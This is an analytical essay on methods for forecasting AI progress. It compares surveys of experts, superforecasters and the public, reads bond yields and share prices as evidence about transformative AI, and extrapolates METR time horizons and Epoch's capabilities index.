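*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, collected forecasts about large language models from biology experts and superforecasters. According to Epoch AI, both groups drastically underestimated how much such models would improve people's biological capabilities, so professional knowledge of biology doesn't seem to have prevented this mistake.

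The biologists may have struggled because the question required two kinds of knowledge. A virologist knows which steps in an experiment usually defeat beginners, while someone who works on language models has a better idea of how quickly their answers are improving. Most of AI Digest's respondents had experience with AI and probably little with laboratory work, and they also thought the higher rating unlikely. Asking one kind of expert is therefore not enough for a question like this, because experts in either field may be guessing about the half they don't know. Even a correct forecast of what a model can explain doesn't show how many people will misuse it, because that also depends on their intentions and skills and on the safeguards around the model.

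### LEAP's panel and how its groups differ

LEAP is the most ambitious of these projects. Its organisers run a new survey every month and plan to continue through 2028. The panel began with the 339 experts and 60 superforecasters described earlier and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the organisers reweight to match the US population. Not everyone answers every survey. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in August and September 2025.

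In the first three survey waves, superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, while the public expected less progress in roughly 70% of comparable forecasts, according to a summary of the launch announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute. By late 2025 the pattern was much the same. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, which covers the fourth wave, reports that when experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress, as they had in the XPT.

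In 2026 superforecasters have sometimes been the more bullish group. The examples in the table come from the fourth wave and two later ones, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The "time horizon" in the table, a measure devised by METR, a group that tests AI systems, is the length of software task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, here 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

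| Question | Survey dates | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year by which three companies with five or fewer employees are worth $10 billion each | Nov–Dec 2025 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
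| Year in which the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | Apr–May 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| An event caused by AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | May–June 2026 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Experts and superforecasters give similar forecasts on most of these questions, and the gap between them on data centres is not statistically significant. The public usually expects much slower progress, but it expects tiny companies with enormous valuations sooner than either of the other groups does. A policymaker would often have received nearly the same number from experts as from superforecasters, so choosing between them matters less than it did in 2022.

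In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. It used a scale from the writer Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

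Revisions like these are modest evidence that the earlier forecasts were too low. A forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next year should raise it now, so over many questions and years her revisions ought to cancel out. If a group keeps revising in one direction, it was probably reacting too slowly to what it already knew. Two surveys nine months apart can't establish such a pattern, because the panel may have seen surprising news between them. The superforecasters moved towards the experts, and about twice as far as the experts moved, which is some evidence that the experts were closer to the truth in 2025. But the same thing would happen if superforecasters had started deferring to experts, or if both groups had become too excited.

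### The first LEAP forecasts to come due

The experts' clearest miss so far was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on its hardest section would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median forecast. Under the question's rules, the 2026 outcome must therefore be at least 33%.

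The experts' error is somewhat less dramatic than it looks, as a reader points out in a comment on the institute's article. The section had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two problems, so they were off by about three.

With so few problems, luck also matters. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would still solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten models of that ability tried independently, there would be nearly a 40% chance that at least one solved five. Only the best score of any model counts, so lucky results raise the outcome and unlucky ones have no effect. Forecasters therefore have to predict the best of many attempts rather than a typical one, which some experts may have overlooked. Forecasts also varied widely, and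 a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. Their forecasts look better than the median so far.

The same may happen with the time-horizon forecasts. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and less than half an hour below the other two groups' medians. A few respondents may have seen the result before answering, in which case the medians slightly overstate the groups' foresight. Nobody can tell yet which group was closest, because the forecasts were for the longest horizon by the end of December. If that is much above 3.5 hours, all three medians will have been too low, and the difference between the two higher ones,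 3.4 and 3.5 hours, will hardly matter.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey ended, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order came close to resolving the question but didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. A forecaster who had expected governments to intervene soon was right about that, but can't yet be scored as correct on this question.

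LEAP's fifth wave included a question about when AI would forecast better than superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more bullish about this than the full report did. Good Judgment's business depends on superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters. This means that their scores are statistically indistinguishable, which isn't enough to settle a question about AI being better.

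### Forecasting what the panel will think

Many of LEAP's newer questions are conditional on how fast AI develops. In the tenth wave (June and July 2026), reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. At most one of those forecasts can ever be compared with an outcome, so the difference between them, which a policymaker would most like to know, can't be scored.

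Scoring such forecasts also requires somebody to decide whether progress was slow or rapid, and the misdescribed LEAP question mentioned earlier was about that decision. LEAP's original report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. The experts had instead estimated the percentage of LEAP panellists who would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the mistake.

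The two figures can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of rapid progress is p. She expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a share b to choose it if not. Her best estimate of the share choosing "rapid" is then

s = pa + (1 − p)b,

so her own probability is

p = (s − b)/(a − b).

If s is 23% and she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, so that a is 100% and b is zero, then p is also 23%. If she expects 80% of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it has happened and 10% to report it when it hasn't, p is about 19%. With 90% and 20%, p is about 4%, and with 60% and 5%, it is about 33%. The same reported number is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about AI, depending on how accurate the expert expects her fellow panellists to be.

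It is also doubtful that respondents answered the question as written. The text was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel has said that he misread it. Nobody knows how many people overlooked the wording, but those who did presumably gave their own probability of rapid progress, so the original description would be right about them by accident.

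The Forecasting Research Institute's team corrected the description but defended the question's design in correspondence with titotal. They argued that a forecast of the panel's verdict can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. They also argued that the mistake has little effect on the report's main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the mistake concerns only one of 18 questions, but points out that this question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and recommends asking people for their own probability as well as their forecast of the panel's verdict.

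Bouchard also raises an objection that the correction doesn't address. Even the "slow" scenario describes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030, although the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. The criteria aren't identical, since the Metaculus question specifies many details that the scenario leaves open. But a panellist who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario had no lower option, and such an ambitious minimum may have led others to see the middle scenario as the cautious one.

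## What share prices and interest rates say about AI

Prediction markets attract little money on AI questions, and most of their AI contracts run for only weeks or months. Bonds and shares attract far more money, and their prices depend on payments that investors expect to receive decades from now. Those prices might therefore provide the long-range forecasts that prediction markets can't. But no bond pays out when AGI arrives, so an observer has to work out what investors would pay if they held a particular belief about AI, and compare that with the actual price.

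The argument for deferring to investors rests on the efficient-market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect the available information because traders can profit by correcting any error. Anyone who thinks a bond is mispriced therefore has to explain why professional traders haven't already profited from the error.

In a 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this argument to "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They estimated that if investors were badly wrong about it, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone. Long-term interest rates were low, so they argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake. They considered this the best outside evidence on the timing of AI, but still one model to weigh among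 several.

### Why riches and extinction would both raise interest rates

The argument is about real interest rates, which are what a lender earns after inflation. Someone who spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $55,000 next year will value an extra dollar less next year, because she will be richer. She will therefore lend a dollar now only if she gets back enough to make up for the difference. She will also want compensation for waiting and for the chance that everyone will have died before the loan is repaid.

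If the value of an extra dollar to her is proportional to one divided by her spending, she is indifferent between lending and spending when

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g) / (1 − δ).

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is her impatience (economists call it time preference), g is the growth of her spending and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. When these numbers are small, r is close to ρ + δ + g. The more general version is

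r = ρ + δ + g/ψ,

where ψ measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. The woman in the example has a ψ of 1. Someone with a lower ψ cares more about keeping her spending steady, so it takes a higher rate to make her save when she expects to be richer later.

With ρ at 1%, the formula gives these real interest rates:

| What people expect | ψ = 1 | ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
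| 2% growth | 3% | 5% |
| 10% growth | 11% | 21% |
| 2% growth and a 3% yearly risk of extinction | 6% | 8% |

Chow and colleagues used growth of 30% a year as their benchmark for AI that remains under human control, which gives a real interest rate of 31% when ψ is 1. Real interest rates in their data never exceeded 5%.

The table assumes that people are certain about growth, but hardly anyone is certain about AI. A bond that pays $1 in 30 years is worthless to an investor in any future where she is dead or so rich that a dollar doesn't matter. If she thinks such futures have probability p, she will pay only 1 − p times what she would otherwise pay for the bond. For a bond that matures in t years, the lower price raises the annual yield by about −ln(1 − p)/t.

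A 20% chance of such a future within 30 years therefore adds only 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year yield, and a 50% chance adds 2.3 points. Ten-year bonds provide better evidence about near-term AI, because a 20% chance within ten years adds 2.2 points to their yield and a 50% chance adds 6.9. All these figures are smaller if money would still have some value after transformative AI. Interest rates can therefore provide evidence against a confident forecast that AI will soon transform the world, but they are much less informative about a 20% chance that it will do so by the 2050s.

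### Does growth raise interest rates in practice?

Chow and colleagues found that in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds were generally followed by faster economic growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar pattern in 39 rich countries using interest rates and growth that were not adjusted for inflation, with exceptions such as Greece, where rates were high because lenders feared a default.

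This evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests. The ten-year periods overlap, the four economies tend to grow together, and interest rates and growth both change slowly, so the data may contain only a few independent observations. Borrowers rather than savers may also explain the link. When companies see many good investments, they borrow more, which raises interest rates, and the investments later produce growth. Interest rates would then predict growth even if savers had no view of the future.

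Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), answers some of these worries. It examines how real rates change when professional forecasters revise their growth expectations and after unexpectedly valuable patents. It also uses surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries to calculate real rates where inflation-linked bonds don't exist. In all these tests, higher expected growth was associated with higher real rates, but none included growth close to 30% a year, because no modern economy has sustained it.

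The evidence on extinction risk is indirect. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi increased life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. They don't show that investors respond in the same way to a danger that would kill everyone, which they may find hard to take seriously.

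### What long-term yields have done since 2022

In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. The US 30-year real yield was below zero in March 2022 and ended that year at 1.6%. Yields have risen a lot since then. The St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) puts the average US 30-year real yield at 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.66% in April 2026. By 23 November it had reached 3.19%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026), and the ten-year real yield was 2.78%. Four days earlier, the US Treasury had sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at 2.903%, which *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) describes as the highest yield at such an auction since July 2002.

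These yields are high by recent standards, but the ten-year real yield was 4.41% in January 2000. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years should expect a much higher ten-year real yield, about 10%, if the yield would be 3% without AI. Chow and colleagues found a relationship between real yields and later growth, though they warn against taking it too seriously. Applied to the current ten-year yield, it gives a growth forecast of nearly 4% a year, which would be excellent over a decade but not a new industrial revolution.

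Halperin drew a similar conclusion in March 2026, when the 30-year yield was 2.75%. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he says that investors don't seem to confidently expect growth of 10% or 30%, but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expect 5%. He also thinks a rapid acceleration is possible in the longer run.

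Yields can't be used for a more precise estimate because the formula's errors are too large. With ordinary growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the formula gives 3%, almost exactly the current 30-year yield. But it also gave 3% in early 2022, when the yield was below zero. That error of three percentage points is larger than the effect of a 50% chance of transformative AI within 30 years.

It is also unclear how much of the recent rise in long-term yields is due to AI. Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge* reports the bank ING's estimate that AI accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and that roughly 70% of this fifth comes from expectations of faster growth. Most of the rest comes from AI-related borrowing, which raises interest rates whether or not lenders expect AI to be transformative. The 30-year real yield rose by 0.61 percentage points between December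 2025 and November 2026. If ING's proportions apply to that rise, expectations of faster growth account for less than 0.1 points of it. The yield would rise by about the same amount if investors raised their probability of transformative AI within 30 years by 2.5 percentage points.

Other analysts differ on how much AI has contributed to the rise in yields. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, uses data on national saving and investment to attribute the rise overwhelmingly to the American budget deficit. Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026) quotes investors who blame both government debt and spending on AI, and Mint's *The robust US economy powers through rate increases and rising bond yields* adds oil prices and the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk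 for markets*, reports that real borrowing costs across major economies have reached their highest level in more than a decade. Purely American causes therefore can't explain the whole rise, but AI and government borrowing both remain possible causes because both are international.

Short-term movements are even harder to interpret. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). It would have risen by the same amount if investors had raised their probability of transformative AI within ten years by about three percentage points, but nothing indicates that they did.

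### Would an investor who expected AGI bet on it?

The efficient-market argument depends on people who know better being able to profit from their knowledge, which is doubtful in this case. An investor who expects extinction, or universal wealth, in 2035 gains nothing from a payment that arrives afterwards. She can profit earlier only if other people change their minds while money still matters. If they don't, she will have tied up her savings for no gain, even though she was right.

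She doesn't need to convince everyone, however. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about a quarter of its price if its yield rises by one percentage point. A modest change in investors' opinion would therefore make her a lot of money, well before any transformation. But she is betting on when other investors will take AI seriously, so her bet could fail even if she is right about AI.

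She could instead save less, as the formula assumes, but one person's spending has no visible effect on the world's supply of savings. Interest rates would rise only if many millions of savers did the same. In that case the interest rate is closer to an average of ordinary savers' opinions than to the judgement of the best-informed traders, so the marginal-trader argument doesn't apply.

Direct bets by a few believers wouldn't move rates much either. If prices weight beliefs by wealth, as in the earlier model of prediction markets, and people with 2% of the wealth think the real rate should be 11% while everyone else thinks it should be 3%, the real rate would be 3.16%. Big investment funds could bet far more if AI specialists persuaded them, and US government bonds are among the easiest assets in the world to trade. But a fund manager who loses money for five years while waiting to be proved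 right will probably lose her clients.

It's also uncertain whether expecting AI would make people save less. A programmer who thinks AI will make investors rich and take her job has a good reason to save more. Chow and colleagues reply that the wealthy, who would gain the most, have more influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit nearly everyone. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mainly produces new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, people might value an extra dollar more after AI than before it.

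Predictions of how AI will affect interest rates depend heavily on a model's assumptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that each household's wealth when AI is invented determines how much automated labour it controls. In its baseline scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before the technology arrives, compared with about 3% without this competition for wealth. A year later, Maresca published a model with the opposite result. In its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who rely on safe bonds become poorer and more eager to save. If the second model is closer to the truth, low interest rates are not evidence that investors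 doubt AI.

### Should one look at shares instead?

Many investors who expect rapid progress in AI buy shares in chip makers and AI developers, which could pay off well before AGI. If these investors are right about AI, the evidence might appear in those share prices while bond yields stay low. The share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, rose about ninefold during 2023 and 2024. Investors at the end of 2022 evidently hadn't foreseen the demand for its chips, just as participants in that year's forecasting tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks. But Nvidia is an example chosen with hindsight, and investors will have overestimated many other companies.

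Chow and colleagues consider share prices a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive. A risk of extinction should lower prices and the prospect of higher profits should raise them, so the two could cancel out. Even without that risk, faster growth doesn't necessarily make shares more valuable, because it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. In a standard formula, a share is worth its next dividend divided by r − g, where r is that interest rate and g is the growth rate of dividends. If dividends grow as fast as the economy and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (ψ) is 1, r − g equals the rate of pure time preference (ρ), so the growth rate has no effect on the price. If ψ is 0.5, shares are worth 33 times the next dividend when growth is 2%, but only 9 times when it is 10%.

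That result applies to the stock market as a whole. A single company can still gain by capturing a larger share of all profits, so its share price reflects investors' expectations about competition as much as about technology. An investor who expects AGI by 2030 could still sell Nvidia's shares because she expects its rivals to offer cheaper chips.

### Bond yields around the release of new models

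Too many things affect the level of interest rates to isolate the effect of AI, but new AI models are released on known dates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US bond yields moved around these releases. The first version covered 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released major models.

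Yields on long-term bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access, and it lasted at least six weeks afterwards.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this could be chance by repeating their calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years and counting how often the changes were as large. The result was statistically significant within 15 trading days of a release, even after a correction for testing many kinds of bond (p = 0.039), but not within 30 trading days (p = 0.13). Another test, which kept the release dates and shifted the bond data forwards and backwards in time, gave weaker results (p = 0.08 and 0.15).

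They then used the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where the date moved earlier. Larger moves in the forecast tended to come with larger changes in yields, at least within the shorter period.

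According to the formula, news of faster progress should have raised yields, but they fell. If the formula is right, investors must have lowered their expectations of growth or of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance). With ψ at 0.5, the average release would have reduced expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these reductions add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid progress in AI eliminated most of the growth that investors expected, or that they had thought an extreme outcome at least 2.9% likely each year and then changed their minds.

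Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. Good news about AI may shift wealth away from the people who price safe bonds, as in Maresca's later model. It may enrich wealthy households that save most of their gains, which would increase demand for bonds. Or it may improve the government's expected finances and make its debt look safer, although the cost of insuring against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases. Ordinary bonds also gained value relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that expected long-run inflation may have fallen.

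The same finding has therefore supported opposite interpretations. The abstract of the first version emphasised lower expected growth or a lower perceived probability of extreme outcomes. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted it in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and answered the title's question with "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors do take transformative AI seriously, since news about AI moves the price of assets that have no direct connection with it. This claim is more cautious than it sounds, because it doesn't specify whether investors expect AI to make people richer or poorer.

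The study's main weakness is that releases are so frequent that the periods it examines overlap. Thirty periods of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the three years contained only about 760, so an average day falls into more than two periods. The researchers used a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but they acknowledge that this works fully only if yields respond to every release in the same way. The result holds if any one release date is removed, but not always if two or three are. One important date, the release of GPT-4, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

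The 30-year real yield also rose by about one percentage point over the whole period, so increases at other times outweighed the declines around releases. Neither Nvidia's share price nor the wider stock market showed a clear pattern around the 30 dates. If investors had learned something important about AI from these models, at least Nvidia's shares would probably have reacted, although traders may have anticipated the releases.

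### Investors and specialists after DeepSeek's release

One model that isn't among those 30 had a large effect on Nvidia's share price. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best available model on many reasoning tests and was free to download. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at only about $5.6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss in stock-market history at that time. Many investors had concluded that if good models were so cheap to train, AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

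The timing of the fall in Nvidia's shares fits poorly with the efficient-market hypothesis. DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure in late December and warned that it excluded earlier research and experiments. AI researchers discussed the figure at the time, but Nvidia's shares fell only a month later, after DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart.

Several specialists said that week that investors had drawn the wrong conclusion. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold each year, and that DeepSeek's model was roughly on that trend. He argued that companies respond to such savings by training better models, and so spend more. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, pointed out that much of the planned spending was for running models for billions of users, not for training them. Satya Nadella,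 the head of Microsoft, predicted that people would use AI much more as it got cheaper.

All three had an interest in this view. Nadella's company sells computing power, Meta was about to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres, and Anthropic needed investors to keep financing expensive models. Amodei was also arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and those controls would have seemed pointless if advanced chips no longer mattered. Not everyone with technical knowledge agreed. Two days before the fall, Jeffrey Emanuel, a software developer and former investment analyst, had published a long essay that gave DeepSeek's efficiency as one of several reasons to bet against Nvidia. The essay circulated widely among investors.

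Spending then rose, as the three had predicted. In early February Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that it would invest about $75 billion in 2025. It raised the figure to $85 billion in July and to more than $90 billion in October. Meta raised its plan for the year from $60–65 billion to at least $70 billion. Nvidia's shares had reached a new record by late June, and its revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was $57 billion, 62% more than a year earlier.

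This is a clear success for the specialists, but the fall in the share price was less foolish than it looks now. Investors might have lowered the price by 17% without expecting Nvidia's sales to collapse. Raising their estimate of the chance that cheap models would halve its profits from 10% to 42% would have been enough. Profits didn't halve. If the specialists had kept their estimate at 10%, they would have given a 90% chance to what happened, compared with the investors' 58%, so the outcome would favour the specialists by only about 1.6 to 1. Investors also began to correct themselves quickly, as the shares rose by 9% the next day. The price before the fall, which other investors had set, turned out to be too low.

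### Analysts' errors on AI companies

Analysts at banks and research firms, who publish forecasts of companies' results, have a longer record. They know the companies well but specialize in finance rather than AI. In May 2023, their average forecast for Nvidia's revenue in the following quarter was about $7.2 billion. Nvidia then announced that it expected $11 billion, over 50% more. Its revenue exceeded the analysts' average forecast in each of the next ten quarters. The gap was 20% in the quarter to July 2023 and less than 2% two years later.

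Ten underestimates in a row are less remarkable than they seem. Companies tend to give cautious guidance that they can beat, and in a typical quarter about two thirds of large American companies report more revenue than analysts forecast. If quarters were independent, a company with a two-thirds chance of beating the forecast each time would do so ten times in a row about 2% of the time. These forecasts also date from shortly before the results, after Nvidia had given its own estimate, so they test knowledge of the company's habits more than foresight about AI.

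Forecasts of a full year's investment are a better test, and analysts did badly on them. According to Goldman Sachs, analysts expected the largest cloud-computing companies to increase their capital spending by about 20% in both 2024 and 2025. The increase was more than 50% in each year. The AI Digest respondents similarly underestimated AI companies' revenue, although the two errors aren't independent, since that revenue helped to justify the spending.

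Analysts' forecasts differ from investors' expectations, however. Nvidia's shares fell by 6% in August 2024 and by 8% in February 2025, each time on the day after the company reported higher revenue than analysts had forecast. Many investors had probably expected even better results, or had learned to add something to the analysts' figures. The analysts' errors are therefore stronger evidence against relying on their forecasts of AI spending than against relying on share prices. They don't show that AI specialists would have done better, because nobody appears to have collected specialists' forecasts of the same companies' revenue and spending over the same years.

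## Whether tracking many indicators beats asking people

Specialists, online crowds and stock analysts have all underestimated AI progress at times, so a forecaster might prefer to extend measured trends instead. The 2022 tournament gives this some support, since neither individual experts nor individual superforecasters beat simple trend extrapolation over all subjects. But extending a trend also takes judgment, and reasonable people can get very different numbers from the same AI data.

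### Building a forecast from measurements

The forecaster chooses a series, such as the best score on a benchmark, and transforms it so that its past values fall roughly on a straight line. Then she decides how many years of data to use, fits the line and extends it.

The transformation matters because a score can't exceed 100%. Suppose the best score rose from 50% to 80% in a year. A straight line would predict 110% a year later. The odds of solving a problem rose from 1:1 to 4:1 over the same year, and another fourfold rise would give 16:1, or a score of 94%. Revenue and computing power have no such ceiling and tend to grow by a percentage each year, so forecasters usually take their logarithm. If such a quantity doubles every d days, its value after t days is its present value times 2^(t/d).

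METR's time horizon also grows by doubling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement. METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to attempt a set of tasks, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

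Here p is the chance that the system completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and the system usually finishes several times faster. Its odds of success aren't even on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each project, so someone who already knows the code may finish a two-hour task much faster.

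### How much the choice of window matters

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the data go. It also gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. The table extends that figure at each of the three rates to February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and to November 2027.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | February 2026 | November 2027 |
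|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 6.9 hours | 71 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 7.9 hours | 254 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 9.4 hours | 1,570 hours |

The window makes only a modest difference over ten weeks, but over two years it makes the difference between less than two weeks of full-time work and about nine months.

All three forecasts for February were too low. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, after publishing the 320-minute figure. But METR's original estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, so the forecasts would have missed by more without the correction.

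However, the miss doesn't show which window was best, because the starting point was too uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. If the true figure was 729 minutes, even the slowest of the three rates would have given a forecast of nearly 16 hours by February.

An earlier test is cleaner, because METR published the forecasting rule in advance and used the same tasks throughout. In March 2025 it reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, had a horizon of 56 minutes. At that rate, the horizon would have been about 2.3 hours by late November, when Opus 4.5 reached 4.8 hours. The forecast was about half the actual figure, so extrapolating a trend can underestimate AI progress, just as people do.

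Relying only on the most recent data is risky, partly because fast growth may have had a temporary cause. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That share can't keep multiplying once it is large. This argument may be wrong, but it depends on knowing how developers train their models, which nobody could learn from the horizon figures alone.

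The unit of measurement could also be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

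The best systems crossed the easy stretch in 2024, which may have made progress look faster than it was. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour nine months later, a doubling roughly every 80 days. Over the next nine months, up to Opus 4.5, the doubling time was about 113 days. This slowdown fits Fithian's explanation, but the jump to Opus 4.6 doesn't, since the record more than doubled in ten weeks.

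### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early systems fail nearly everything on it and later ones solve nearly everything. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by placing many benchmarks on a common scale. It gives every model an ability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, and chooses these numbers so that the formula

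expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the scores that models actually achieved.

Suppose a model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 10% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The model's ability is then 2.2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2.2 units below the new one's. If a later model scores 50% on the new benchmark, its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, so it is 2.2 units more able than the first model. On the old benchmark, its expected score is 99%, only nine percentage points higher than the first model's. As long as some models have taken both tests, the scale can continue after the old benchmark has stopped being informative.

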